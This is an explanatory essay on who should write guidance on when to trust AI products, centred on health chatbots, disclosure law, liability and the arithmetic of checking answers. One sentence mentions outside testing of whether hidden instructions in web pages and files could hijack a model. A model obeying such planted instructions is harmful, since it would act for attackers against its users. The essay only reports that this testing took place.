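# Who should write the guidance on when to trust AI products

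## What trust guidance for AI products is and who writes it

Trust guidance for an AI product tells users which tasks they can rely on it for, under what conditions and with what checks. The companies that sell AI products write a good deal of it. Consumer groups, hospitals, universities, medical associations and government agencies also write it, and their advice often differs from the companies'. In health, the choice of whose guidance users should get affects many people. AARP, the association for older Americans, cites a poll by the health policy nonprofit KFF that found 32 percent of American adults turn to AI for health information and advice.

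Suppose one of them feels tightness in her chest late in the evening and asks ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, whether it can wait until morning. ChatGPT replies that the most likely cause is a strained muscle. Several texts bear on whether she can rely on that answer.

The guidance nearest to the user is the short notice beside a chatbot's text box. In 2023, ChatGPT carried a notice that it "may produce inaccurate information about people, places, or facts". The programmer Simon Willison called this clearly inadequate in *ChatGPT should include inline tips*. This kind of notice is the same whether the user asks about chest pain or the capital of Mongolia.

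Under OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which are her contract with the company, she has agreed not to treat the chatbot's output as her sole source of truth or as a substitute for professional advice. Where the law allows such a cap, OpenAI will owe her at most a hundred dollars or a year's fees, whichever is greater. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) also contain a statement of intended use, which describes what the company means the product to be for and excludes "the diagnosis or treatment of any health condition".

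OpenAI also publishes system cards, reports in which an AI company describes a model's tests, abilities and known faults. The health chapter of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model scored 64.7 on HealthBench Professional, a test of tasks that clinicians bring to a chatbot, and 58.3 on the more general HealthBench. Both scores are out of 100 and adjusted for the length of the answers. They are marks against a grading scheme, not the share of answers that were right, and the chapter gives no separate results for physical emergencies such as a heart attack. A later chapter covers factual errors, using conversations that users had flagged as wrong, and OpenAI warns against reading the results as error rates in ordinary use.

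Organizations outside the company also publish guidance. *Can You Trust AI for Health Questions?*, from the product-testing organization Consumer Reports, recommends telling the chatbot to use only reputable medical sources, following the links to check them, and talking to a doctor about the result. The American Medical Association (AMA), which represents US physicians, is blunter. Its one-page sheet for patients, *AI Chatbots for Health* (2026), warns them not to rely on AI for emergencies or diagnosis, and to seek immediate care or call 911 for serious or sudden symptoms.

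Only the AMA's sheet answers her question, but it gives the same answer for every chatbot, good or bad, and cites no test of any of them. OpenAI does not answer it, though it has far more data on ChatGPT than the AMA does.

### What counts as trust guidance

Much of what a vendor (the company that develops or sells the product) publishes about reliability serves another purpose, such as winning users. In *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026), for example, OpenAI invites Americans to connect their medical records, prints a testimonial from an early user and describes one model as its strongest yet for health. The reminder that ChatGPT can still make mistakes comes well down the page, after a favorable account of its testing. Everything on the page may be true, but it is a poor place to learn which health questions not to ask ChatGPT.

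A legal disclaimer settles who bears the loss when something goes wrong. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* quotes Brenda Leong, who directs the AI division of the law firm ZwillGen, as saying that OpenAI intended its terms to "overtly shift as much responsibility to the user" as it could. OpenAI did not comment on its intent, so this is a lawyer's reading, though a natural one. Unlike guidance, a disclaimer doesn't depend on how accurate the product is. If the product became twice as accurate about chest pain overnight, guidance on chest pain would be out of date, but the disclaimer could stay the same.

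Safety certification is also different from trust guidance. *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024), from the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), uses a definition from the research institute Data & Society, in which an independent body states that a system has met criteria set in advance. This is a judgment about the system, and a certified product can still be weak at many of the tasks people use it for. Users can't tell from the certificate alone which tasks those are.

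The categories overlap. OpenAI's service terms are mostly disclaimer, but they also prohibit using ChatGPT for Healthcare, the hospital product, to analyze medical images or ECG waveforms, the heart traces a doctor would order for our patient. This rule is guidance because it names a task and a limit, even though it is in a contract that few clinicians will open.

Guidance also varies in how useful it is. OpenAI's help article *Does ChatGPT tell the truth?* lists typical errors, such as invented quotations and citations, and recommends treating answers as a first draft. Its one specific warning is that ChatGPT cannot reliably judge whether an AI wrote a given text. The article gives no error rates and doesn't cover health. OpenAI's *A family guide to help teens use AI responsibly* is more useful because it explains that errors are more likely when a question is ambiguous, when the details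 are very complex or specific, or when the answer depends on recent events. Willison wanted something narrower still, and mocked up a warning that a user can act on. It would appear when someone asked for legal precedents and warn that ChatGPT was very likely to invent cases.

### Calibrated trust

The aim of all such text is "calibrated trust", which means relying on a product as much as its reliability on the task warrants. Microsoft's designers call much the same thing "appropriate reliance", and the UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) uses the phrase "justified trust". People can rely on a product too much or too little.

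*A Man Asked ChatGPT How to Cut Salt From His Diet* (Illingworth, 2026) retells a case of too much trust. A 60-year-old man who wanted to remove chloride from his diet consulted ChatGPT and read that bromide could replace it. He ate sodium bromide instead of table salt for three months. He then went to an emergency department, convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him. His bromide level was 1,700 milligrams per litre (the top of the reference range is 7.3), and he spent three weeks in hospital. One question to a pharmacist would probably have prevented this. When Illingworth put the man's question to four chatbots in October 2026, none repeated the mistake, and the problem was now what their answers left out. A warning about the bromide error would by then have been out of date for those products.

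Too little trust also causes harm, but this is harder to see because people rarely report the advice that a patient ignored. The headline of TechRadar's *We almost let my dad sleep through a stroke* describes one near miss. The family credits ChatGPT with stopping them from letting the father sleep. If they had followed a rule to disregard chatbots on anything urgent, he might have slept on. This is a single story from a family for whom things went well, so it can't show how often chatbots correctly identify a stroke.

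A second case is the suit that Scott Winters, a Florida pastor, filed against OpenAI in July 2026. According to Reuters' *ChatGPT advice kept man from seeking medical treatment* (2026), Winters alleges that a since-retired model recommended he stay home and limit his movement, and that he then nearly died of a blood clot in the lungs. No court has yet ruled on the claim, but the two cases together suggest that how far to trust a chatbot depends on what it advises. A user wrongly sent to hospital loses an evening, while one wrongly told to stay home may die. Reassurance therefore needs to be much more reliable than advice to seek care, and there is reason to doubt that ChatGPT's is reliable enough. EMARKETER's *OpenAI’s broader ‘Health in ChatGPT’ rollout tests consumer trust in AI* mentions a test of 60 clinical scenarios in which an early version of the health product missed about 52 percent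 of the emergencies.

Calibration is difficult because reliability depends on both the product and its user. The Conversation's *AI is now very good at diagnosing health problems* (2026) rates AI as strong at diagnosis but doctors as better at weighing treatments. The AMA's sheet, from three months earlier, states flatly that AI can't diagnose. Both may be giving sensible advice. Consumer Reports describes a 2026 study in which AI models usually identified a relevant condition when given the full facts of a case, but did less well when ordinary people chatted with them about the same case, because the people left things out. Mayo Clinic's *Can you trust AI for health advice?* describes two people who reported the same symptoms in different words, only one of whom got the correct answer, which was to seek emergency care. A high score on complete case files is therefore weak evidence of how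 well a product will serve a frightened person typing on a phone.

A warning does not reliably lower trust to the right level. Microsoft cautions in *Hugging Chat*, a design example based on another chatbot's notice, that measures against overreliance can backfire, and it advises designers to test them on a product's actual users. According to Techlicious, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in mid-2025 that people trusted ChatGPT to a very high degree, and added, "It should be the tech that you don't trust that much." ChatGPT had carried a notice about inaccurate information since at least 2023.

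### Two considerations that pull apart

Choosing an author is hard because the vendor, which knows the product best, also gains or loses by what the guidance says. It has two conflicts of interest. It earns more if people use the product more, which gives it a reason to play down faults. It also pays less in court if it has warned against everything, which gives it a reason to write warnings so broad that nobody could follow them and still use the product. OpenAI's own pages illustrate both. In July 2026 it offered to help users compare a new lab result with earlier ones and consider the factors across options a doctor had discussed with them. In its November service terms, it said it did not intend them to use its services for diagnosis or treatment. A lawyer can reconcile the two statements, but neither is much use to the woman with the chest pain.

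Independent bodies, meaning authors that do not sell the product, have interests too. The American Medical Association (AMA) represents physicians, and its chief executive, John Whyte, introduced its patient sheet in *New AMA infographic helps patients safely navigate AI in healthcare* by saying that medical expertise "remains irreplaceable". Mayo Clinic, a hospital system, tells readers to check a chatbot's answers against trusted websites and lists its own first. These interests don't make the advice wrong, but a medical association risks little by being too cautious about AI, so its errors will probably be mostly on the side of caution.

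Vendors, however, have an information advantage, because they know things about their products that outsiders cannot readily find out. OpenAI could build its test of factual errors from real conversations because it holds them. It also knew that, among people with early access to its health feature, more than 70 percent of health conversations took place outside the dedicated health space, which matters a great deal for where a warning should appear. Outsiders can question the product and grade its answers, and HealthBench is public, but they cannot see what millions of people ask or which answers users complain about. Ateev Mehrotra, a physician at Brown University, told Consumer Reports that some of the information is inaccurate, "and it's hard for the user to know where."

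Hence the difficulty. Moving the pen away from the vendor weakens the conflict of interest and, unless something else changes, throws away the information.

### Five ways to arrange the writing

There are five main arrangements, and each has a working example, though for two of them the example has to come from outside AI.

1. The vendor writes alone. OpenAI's help article on whether ChatGPT tells the truth is a case: the company chooses the contents and can revise them when it likes.
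2. The vendor drafts and a regulator approves. American drug labels work this way: the manufacturer writes the text and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must accept it before the drug goes on sale.
3. A regulator fixes the template and the vendor fills it in. On packaged food in the United States, the FDA prescribes the lines and layout of the Nutrition Facts panel, and the food company supplies the numbers.
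4. An independent body writes from its own tests. ECRI, a patient-safety nonprofit, put chatbot misuse at the top of its yearly list of health technology hazards. Among its evidence, according to RISE's *AI chatbot misuse tops annual list of health technology hazards*, was a chatbot's confident approval of an electrode placement that could burn a surgical patient.
5. Several authors divide the parts. OpenAI publishes test results and known faults for its models, while Cal Poly, a California university, tells its own people to use ChatGPT for brainstorming and general explanations and to keep it away from decisions that could affect their health or finances. The university here is a deployer, an organization that puts someone else's product to use.

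In the second arrangement, the regulator doesn't write the guidance but must approve it before it is published. No regulator does this for a general chatbot's health advice. The AMA moved in that direction in April 2026 when it asked Congress for FDA review of any chatbot that diagnoses or treats mental health conditions, as Medical Economics reports. That review would cover the product, but it would cover the wording of the product's guidance only if Congress or the FDA chose to include it.

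A document can mix these arrangements. OpenAI wrote the GPT-6 Astra system card, but the card includes results from Gray Swan, an outside firm that tested whether hidden instructions in web pages and files could hijack the model. OpenAI decided which outside results to print.

### Who argues for what

Some would leave the guidance to vendors, on the ground that vendors know most and should answer for harm. NTIA comes close to this view. It holds that those who release AI systems should be responsible for proving that the systems perform as claimed, and should keep proving it as long as the systems are in use. In support, it quotes three advocacy groups, Accountable Tech, AI Now and EPIC, which want companies to show that their products are not harmful so that poorly funded agencies and injured users do not have to show that they are. The groups want the burden on companies because they do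 not trust companies' good will. A burden of proof does not give vendors the right to write the guidance, but whoever must prove a claim will usually want to word it. The argument is weakest in its premise that vendors answer for harm. A company that has capped its liability at a hundred dollars will pay little for the harm it causes, unless courts refuse to enforce the cap.

Others want outsiders in charge because outsiders have less reason to distort the truth. Winters takes this view in his lawsuit, which asks the court to halt the rollout of OpenAI's health product until third parties have audited its safety. OpenAI began opening the product to American adults the day after he filed. Winters has an obvious stake, but people without one have made similar arguments, and NTIA thinks voluntary certification could help buyers if it is rigorous and independent enough. In comments to NTIA, Engine,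 which speaks for startups, warned that mandatory licensing would build a "regulatory moat" around the large companies. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, commented that audits before release may miss how a system behaves once people use it in particular settings. The first objection is much weaker against guidance than against licensing, since Consumer Reports needs nobody's permission to publish and keeps nobody out of the market. The second applies fully to guidance, because an outsider who tests a chatbot in March and publishes in May may be describing a product that has already changed.

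The third position is that the work should be split, and the British government holds a version of it. Its guide to AI assurance (measuring, evaluating and communicating whether a system is trustworthy) gives roles to companies' internal teams, outside assurance firms, standards organizations and regulators. Common standards matter most to the scheme because they let one party rely on another's findings. In the guide's words, "without standards we have advice, not assurance". In theory, this is the most attractive of the three positions, since it could leave the facts with the party that has them and give the judgement to someone with less to gain. It is also the most demanding, because the vendor has to hand over what it knows and someone has to be responsible for the whole text. The woman with the chest pain already has guidance split among a notice, two contracts, a system card and two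 sheets of outside advice, but nobody is responsible for making them agree.

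## Find out what the law already makes the vendor write

For some AI products, the law already assigns the job of writing the guidance, nearly always to the vendor. The rules differ more in who checks the vendor's text, when they check it, and which readers it must be written for. The table lists the main EU and US rules as of early December 2026.

| Rule | Who writes | What the text must cover | Who checks | For whom |
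|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems (from December 2027) | Vendor | Purpose, accuracy, risks, human oversight | Usually the vendor, later the authorities | Organizations that use the system |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Maker of the model | Intended tasks, limits, technical details | EU and national authorities | Companies that build on the model, and the authorities |
| FDA device rules | Manufacturer | Intended use, directions, warnings | FDA, usually before sale | Clinicians or patients |
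| US "source attributes" rule (until December 28, 2026) | Developer of health-record software | 31 facts about each predictive tool | Certification bodies | Hospitals and clinicians |
| FTC substantiation rule | Nobody has to write | Nothing, but claims need evidence | FTC, after publication | Not applicable |
| Product liability | Vendor, to protect itself | Foreseeable dangers | Courts, after an injury | Users |

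### High-risk systems in the EU

Most of the AI Act's heavier duties apply only to systems it classes as high-risk. Annex III lists many of these by use, such as ranking job applicants, scoring borrowers and triaging emergency patients. Article 13 requires the vendor, which the Act calls the provider, to supply instructions for use with every high-risk system.

If a bank buys software that scores loan applicants, Article 13 requires the vendor to tell the bank what the software is for and what accuracy to expect, including the metric used and any known circumstances that could change the figure. The vendor must also explain how the software could endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, both in normal use and under reasonably foreseeable misuse, such as a loan officer treating the score as a final decision. The instructions must set out measures for human oversight, which might mean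 explaining how a reviewer can recognize and override a doubtful score. Where appropriate, they must also state how well the software performs for particular groups of people and what input data it needs. They must also cover planned changes, maintenance and record-keeping.

This is close to a specification for good trust guidance, but the vendor writes the guidance for the bank. The Act's definition of a deployer leaves out people who use a system for personal, non-professional purposes. The bank must follow the instructions and tell applicants that it uses such a system in decisions about them, but it doesn't have to give them the accuracy figures.

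Usually nobody outside the vendor has to approve the instructions before the system goes on sale. For most uses in Annex III, the vendor assesses its own compliance, and national authorities can demand its documents afterwards. The law fixes the headings and the vendor fills them in, as with the Nutrition Facts panel. But unlike a food company, which can't decide what counts as a calorie, an AI vendor can choose its own measure of accuracy, at least until technical standards narrow the choice.

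None of this binds vendors yet. The duties were due to start on August 2, 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on July 27, according to the law firm Cooley. *EU AI Act Update* (2026), from the law firm Orrick, gives December 2, 2027 as the new start date for Annex III systems. For high-risk systems embedded in other products, Leaseurope, which represents leasing companies, gives August 2, 2028. A system already on the market by the relevant date is generally exempt until its design changes significantly. A bank that buys this winter therefore has no legal claim to Article 13 instructions, but it can copy the list into its purchase contract with little downside.

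### General-purpose models

The Act has separate rules for the models underneath chatbots. For general-purpose models released since August 2025, meaning models that can do many different tasks, Article 53 requires the maker to keep technical documentation for the authorities. The maker must also give companies that build on the model enough information to understand what it can and cannot do. Annex XII lists what this information must cover, including the model's intended tasks, acceptable-use policy, input formats and some details of its training data, but not error rates. Makers of the most powerful models must also document their evaluation results for the authorities. All makers must publish a summary of the training content, which won't help anyone decide whether to believe an answer.

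This causes trouble for the bank's supplier if it built its scoring software on a general-purpose model. It will have to state an accuracy figure for a product whose core it did not make. It can't copy the figure from the model's documentation, so it will have to run its own tests.

### Medical devices in the United States

*FDA Oversight* (Sandalow, Adams and Loud, 2025), a report for the Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank, describes a similar problem. In November 2024, advisers to the FDA recommended that the agency require makers of generative AI devices to disclose training data and estimated error rates, but noted that this information may be hard to get when the underlying model comes from a company like OpenAI.

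US law treats software as a medical device if its manufacturer intends it to diagnose, cure, mitigate, treat or prevent disease. By July 2025 the FDA had publicly listed more than 1,250 AI-enabled devices, about three quarters of them in radiology. The manufacturer writes the labeling, including the product's instructions. Federal law requires adequate directions and warnings and forbids false or misleading statements. In its application, the manufacturer must specify the conditions, patients and settings the device is intended for, and the FDA reviews whether the device is safe and effective for them.

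How far a reader can rely on the FDA's acceptance depends on how the agency reviewed the device. The riskiest devices need robust clinical evidence. Many AI tools go through 510(k) clearance, in which the manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, often without a clinical trial. A doctor who reads the label of a cleared device can't assume that anyone tested it prospectively on patients.

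Under draft guidance from the FDA (2025), manufacturers should state plainly that a device uses AI and how the AI serves the device's purpose. According to Sandalow and colleagues, the FDA also expects labels to cover inputs and outputs, measured performance, known risks and possible sources of bias, in accessible language if patients or caregivers will use the device. In FDA guidance, "should" marks a recommendation, so a manufacturer may try to satisfy the agency in another way. The trade publication MedTech Dive reported in April 2026 that the FDA still planned to issue a final version.

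The FDA also partly addresses the problem of products that change after the text is finished. A manufacturer can submit a "predetermined change control plan" that describes the updates it expects to make and how it will test them. Once the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those updates without a new review. The plan includes labeling or notification requirements for the changes, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*. No comparable rule requires a chatbot's publisher to revise its help pages when it replaces the model.

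### How intended use decides which rules apply

All these device rules depend on intended use, which the vendor strongly influences. Sandalow and colleagues give the example of a tool that transcribes clinical notes. It would probably fall outside FDA oversight, but if the same software began suggesting diagnoses, the FDA could regulate that function.

Two health apps that run on the same model can face different labeling rules because of how their makers describe them. A company that advertises its app as a way to detect heart attacks is selling a medical device and would have to submit its labeling to the FDA. A company that describes its app as a source of health information and says it does not diagnose could probably publish whatever disclaimer it chose, even though a user with chest pain could type the same words into both apps and get the same reply. Some developers design their products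 to stay outside the FDA's jurisdiction, for instance by avoiding explicit medical claims or presenting the product as a wellness tool. Consumers may not realize that the FDA has not reviewed these products. The FDA may also choose not to enforce its requirements for a low-risk product that technically meets the definition of a device, as it often does with software that logs weight or gives medication reminders.

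OpenAI's service terms exclude diagnosis and treatment in wording quite close to the legal definition of a medical device. That clause alone doesn't settle whether a product is a device. Under its regulations, the FDA considers a company's objective intent, which it can infer from the product's advertising, design or distribution. The AI Act likewise treats promotional material and sales statements as evidence of a system's intended purpose. A disclaimer would therefore give little protection to a company whose advertisements promised to catch heart attacks. A company whose marketing is as cautious as its terms has a much better chance of falling outside these rules, even if it knows that many people ask about chest pain.

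The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 separately excludes software that supports a clinician's decision from the definition of a medical device if, among other conditions, the clinician can independently review the basis for its recommendations. This exclusion does not cover software that advises patients directly.

The law can also require the deployer, rather than the vendor, to write the guidance if the system's intended use changes. Under Article 25 of the AI Act, an organization that changes the purpose of an AI system so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. Once those duties apply, a bank that used a general chatbot to score borrowers would have to write the Article 13 instructions itself. Anyone deciding who should write the guidance for an internal tool should check this first, because the duty may fall on their own employer.

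### Source attributes in health-record software

Many of the predictive tools that hospitals use fall outside FDA device review, but a different federal rule has covered some of them since January 2025. The rule comes from the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which sets the requirements for certifying electronic health-record software. Developers that build predictive tools into certified software must give users "source attributes", facts that help them judge whether a tool is valid, fair and safe (Mintz, *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, 2024). The Nonalgorithmic blog post *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) counts 31 of them. They include who built and funded the tool, which patients it is for, its known risks, how the developer validated it and how it performs. The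 California Attorney General (2026) compared them to a nutrition label.

ONC has repealed the requirement, effective December 28, 2026, according to *Department of Health and Human Services*, a review by GAO, Congress's audit office. Developers must therefore comply for a few more weeks. The repeal also ends their certification duty to manage the risks of these tools. That duty included monitoring for drift, the change in a model's performance over time, according to Pennic (2026) in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*.

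ONC gave its reasons when it proposed the repeal in the Federal Register (2025). It had no publicly available evidence that "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" had opened a source attribute. It had once estimated that better-informed choices of sepsis-detection tools could save up to $3 billion over ten years, but had since found no research showing that the requirement improved how hospitals choose or use AI. Developers also complained that the rule burdened them but did not cover other companies selling similar AI.

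These are serious points against any plan that relies on disclosure alone, but the evidence for them is thin. ONC was writing within a year of the requirement's start, so it is not surprising that hospitals had not published counts of how often their staff opened a screen. ONC based the claim that most clinicians lack the time or background to use the information on a letter from the developers' trade association, which was asking for deregulation.

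Nonalgorithmic reports that a large majority of public comments opposed the repeal. Some commenters argued that the real readers were the hospital staff who buy and oversee the tools. This seems right, because a nurse responding to a sepsis alert doesn't need a description of the training data, but the committee deciding whether to buy the alert does. After December 28, a committee that wants this information will have to ask for it, preferably in the contract and again at each update. For tools outside FDA review, the main remaining federal rule prohibits discrimination.

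### Claims about accuracy

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) polices the claims vendors choose to make. Under its substantiation rule, a company must have a reasonable basis for a factual claim about its product before making it. The rule covers general chatbots as well as specialized tools. The FTC applied the rule in *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025), alleging that the company lacked evidence for the accuracy figure it gave for its detector of AI-written text.

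The rule does not require anyone to publish guidance, and it may even discourage companies from publishing the precise guidance that users need. A company needs evidence to claim that its chatbot recognizes 95 percent of heart attacks, but not to warn that the chatbot can make mistakes. Precise text is therefore more expensive and riskier to publish than vague text.

The FTC can also act against misleading omissions, so a vendor that advertises its successes may not be free to hide its failures. But the FTC acts after publication, chooses its cases, and changes its priorities with the administration. DiResta (2026), in *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation*, describes a significant shift in federal AI policy after a January 2025 order directed agencies to revisit their actions under the previous AI order. The FTC's silence about a vendor's claims therefore doesn't mean that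 it approves of them.

### Liability for failing to warn

Courts also influence the text, because in most American states a product can be legally defective if its maker gave no reasonable warning of a foreseeable risk. An injured user generally has to show that the maker knew or should have known of the danger, that its warning was inadequate, and that a better one would have made a difference.

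Courts have not settled whether a chatbot counts as a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims over a companion chatbot go forward in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. At that early stage, the judge treated the app as a product for claims about alleged defects in its design, but not for claims about the ideas it expressed. A chatbot's false reassurance about chest pain could be seen as either a design defect or an expressed idea.

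The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products that reach the market after December 9, 2026, and expressly includes software. When a court decides whether a product is defective, it must consider the labeling, the instructions and the uses the maker could reasonably foresee. The injured person doesn't have to prove that the maker was careless. The maker also can't limit its liability by contract, so a cap like the $100 in OpenAI's terms would have no effect on a claim under the directive.

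It is less certain that the directive covers bad advice. Its preamble states that information is not a product. In 2021, under the old directive, the EU's Court of Justice considered an Austrian newspaper column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes. A reader who followed the advice had a toxic skin reaction. The court held that the newspaper was not a defective product. A chatbot vendor would no doubt compare its product's answers to that column, while an injured user would reply that software generated the answer and that software is now a product. The user has a reasonable argument, but no court has yet ruled on it under the new directive. The directive excludes purely financial losses in any case, so it would not help someone who lost money on a chatbot's tax advice.

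Where liability does apply, it pushes vendors to warn and also to over-warn, since people who ignored good advice because of an excessive warning will hardly ever sue. Suppose a vendor's tests show that its chatbot handles chest pain well but often misses strokes. The most useful guidance would report both results. A cautious lawyer would see the chest pain result as a promise that someone might quote in court, and would prefer to tell users not to rely on the chatbot for medical advice. Users would then not learn that the chatbot is more reliable for chest pain than for strokes.

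The law limits this to some extent. American courts ask whether a warning was adequate, so a vague sentence may not protect a vendor that knew of a specific danger. Under the preamble to the EU directive, a company can't escape liability simply by listing every conceivable side effect. But courts apply these principles only after someone has been hurt, and a lawyer drafting beforehand will still tend to add warnings. A regulator's approval of the wording might give the vendor confidence to be specific, but American litigation over how far approval protects a company has mainly concerned drug labels.

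### General chatbots used for advice

These rules don't cover most of what people ask general chatbots. Under Article 50 of the AI Act, a chatbot's vendor must make sure users know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious, but it doesn't have to tell them which answers to trust. The high-risk duties will apply only if the vendor intends the chatbot for one of the listed uses or sells it as part of certain regulated products. FDA labeling rules apply only if the chatbot is a medical device, and the source-attribute requirements only ever applied to certified health-record software. The FTC can object to the text only if a claim or omission is misleading, and a court can act only if a user has been injured.

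So none of these rules requires anyone to tell the woman with chest pain how well ChatGPT distinguishes a strained muscle from a heart attack. The same is true for someone who asks it about an eviction notice or a pension. OpenAI can write as much or as little on these subjects as it likes, as long as what it writes is not misleading. Consumer Reports or the American Medical Association can write about them too, but the rules give them no right to see OpenAI's records of ChatGPT's mistakes.

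## Divide the guidance into parts and ask who can know each

OpenAI's records would help anyone writing guidance on when to trust ChatGPT, but no vendor's records contain everything a user needs. When a screening tool flags a patient, for example, the clinic has to know how common the disease is among its own patients before it can decide whether to believe the result, and the vendor has no data on those patients. Whoever chooses the author should therefore first divide the guidance into parts and ask who can know each one.

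| Part of the guidance | Who knows it best | What an outsider would need |
|---|---|---|
| Error rates by task | Vendor, for the tasks it has tested | The product, cases with known answers, experts to grade the results |
| Known failure patterns | Vendor, from complaints and its own tests | Complaint and incident records, or a great deal of probing |
| What changed in the latest version | Vendor | Notice of each update, and the old version for comparison |
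| How common the condition is where the tool is used | Deployer | The deployer's records |
| Cost of an undetected error | Users, deployers and the people their decisions affect | Evidence from those people about what errors have cost them |
| Cost of checking | Whoever would do the checking | Timings from real work |
| The resulting advice | Nobody alone | All of the above, and a judgment about which risks are acceptable |

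The vendor's advantage is greatest for version changes. OpenAI knows when it replaced a model and what it was trying to fix. An outsider who asks ChatGPT the same hundred questions every month can notice that some answers have changed, but can only guess at the effect on other questions. Once the vendor withdraws the old version, outsiders can't test it on new questions.

For error rates, the vendor's advantage is smaller than it looks, because a vendor sees what people ask but seldom learns what happened to them. If the woman with chest pain goes to bed reassured and has a heart attack that night, the hospital may treat her, but OpenAI sees only a conversation that ended without a complaint, unless she has connected her medical records. OpenAI built its test of factual errors from conversations that users had flagged, and users can flag only the mistakes they notice.

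Companies that make general-purpose models know even less about the settings where other firms use them. Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) point out in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* that testing a finished system takes knowledge of its setting that makers of the underlying model often lack. A bank that scores loan applicants knows its default rate and how long a loan officer needs to review a file. Its software supplier could ask for those figures, but the company that made the underlying model may not know that the bank uses it.

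The harm from an undetected error is harder to settle, because people can disagree about whose loss counts. If the scoring tool wrongly refuses a loan, the bank loses some interest and the applicant may lose a house. A bank that counted only its own loss would tell its staff to check too few refusals. Checking also takes some people longer than others. A pharmacist can verify a dose in a minute, while a patient may have to wait for an appointment.

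### When to believe an alarm

Suppose a vendor truthfully reports that its screening tool for a disease has 90 percent sensitivity and 90 percent specificity. This means the tool raises an alarm for 90 percent of people who have the disease (sensitivity) and raises no alarm for 90 percent of people who don't (specificity). A doctor who reads these figures might well expect nine in ten alarms to be right.

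A specialist clinic where 10 percent of patients have the disease and a general practice where 1 percent do would get these results from 1,000 patients each:

| | Specialist clinic | General practice |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease | 100 | 10 |
| Correct alarms | 90 | 9 |
| False alarms | 90 | 99 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 50% | about 8% |
| Cases missed | 10 | 1 |
| Share of silent results that are wrong | 1.2% | 0.1% |

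The general formula, with each quantity written as a fraction between 0 and 1, is:

share of alarms that are right = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

Prevalence is the share of patients who have the disease. When it is low, most patients are healthy, so even a small error rate among them can produce more false alarms than correct ones.

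The vendor's figures are true in both places, but the same advice would not suit both. The specialist clinic has to follow up two alarms to find one case, and the general practice has to follow up twelve. Twelve follow-ups may be acceptable if each is a blood test, but not if each is surgery. For half of the general practice's alarms to be right, the vendor would have to raise specificity to about 99.1 percent while keeping sensitivity the same. However, the general practice has more reason than the clinic to trust the tool when it raises no alarm.

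A single accuracy figure would be even less useful, because a tool that never raised an alarm would be correct for 99 percent of the patients in the general practice.

The vendor can publish sensitivity and specificity, together with a table showing how reliable an alarm is at various levels of prevalence. The clinic then has to estimate its own prevalence to find the row that applies, which may take some effort because its records contain only diagnosed cases. Sensitivity can also be lower than the vendor reports if the clinic's patients have milder disease than the people in the vendor's tests, so a careful clinic would run the tool on some of its own past cases before relying on the table.

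The woman with chest pain has a similar problem, but no clinic to solve it for her. How much she should rely on a reassuring answer depends on how likely a heart attack was before she asked, which varies with her age and medical history. ChatGPT could ask her about both, but a notice that is the same for every user can't account for either.

### When an answer is worth checking

Checking everything is often a waste of time, and checking nothing can be ruinous. A simple rule is to check an answer when

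error rate × share of errors the check catches × loss from an undetected error > cost of the check.

The left side is the average loss that a check prevents. Dividing the cost of the check by the other two quantities gives the error rate above which checking is worthwhile.

Suppose a shop uses a chatbot to draft replies to customers. Checking a draft takes $2 worth of an employee's time and catches 80 percent of the errors. Some replies promise refunds, and an error in one of them costs the shop $500, so the threshold for checking them is an error rate of 2 / (0.8 × 500), or 0.5 percent. Other replies give opening hours, and an error costs $10 in goodwill, which raises the threshold to 2 / (0.8 × 10), or 25 percent.

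If the chatbot makes errors in 2 percent of both kinds of reply, and each check takes $2 of effort, checking a refund promise prevents an average loss of $8, while checking opening hours prevents an average loss of 16 cents. The shop should therefore check every refund promise but not the opening hours. The vendor can supply only one of the four numbers in the rule, the error rate.

An average error rate can also mislead. Suppose an error costs $100, which puts the threshold at 2.5 percent, and the vendor reports a 2 percent error rate across all requests. The shop would conclude that it need not check anything. But if about a fifth of requests are complicated, and the chatbot gets 10 percent of those wrong and 0.1 percent of the simple ones, the average is still about 2 percent, and the shop should be checking every complicated request. Users therefore need error rates by task, with tasks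 divided into categories they can recognize in their own work.

The rule assumes that an error does no harm if the employee catches it. It also works with averages, which suits a shop that sends thousands of replies better than a person who asks one question and could not bear the loss. And it requires measuring the loss in the same units as the burden of checking. The woman with chest pain may reasonably refuse to put a price on her life, but she still has to decide whether an evening in an emergency department is worth it. The American Medical Association advises seeking immediate care for serious or sudden symptoms, which in effect treats the loss as too large for any chatbot's error rate to matter. That may well be right for chest pain, but it is a judgment about values that product data can't settle.

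A vendor that writes "no need to check routine answers" is guessing how much its readers would lose from an error and how much their time is worth. The advice to "always verify important information" leaves out the error rate, which the vendor may be the only one to know. A vendor could avoid both problems by stating the error rate for each task and describing the kind of user it had in mind when it wrote the advice.

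The same thresholds affect how much work an outsider must do to test the product. If a chatbot answers 11 randomly chosen questions on a task without an error, a tester can be 95 percent confident that its error rate is below 25 percent. To be equally confident that the rate is below 0.5 percent, the tester needs about 600 answers without an error for one task and one version of the product, and someone has to grade each one. Outside testing therefore takes more work where errors are more harmful, which is also where users would gain most from the vendor's much larger store of data.

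### How much outsiders already test

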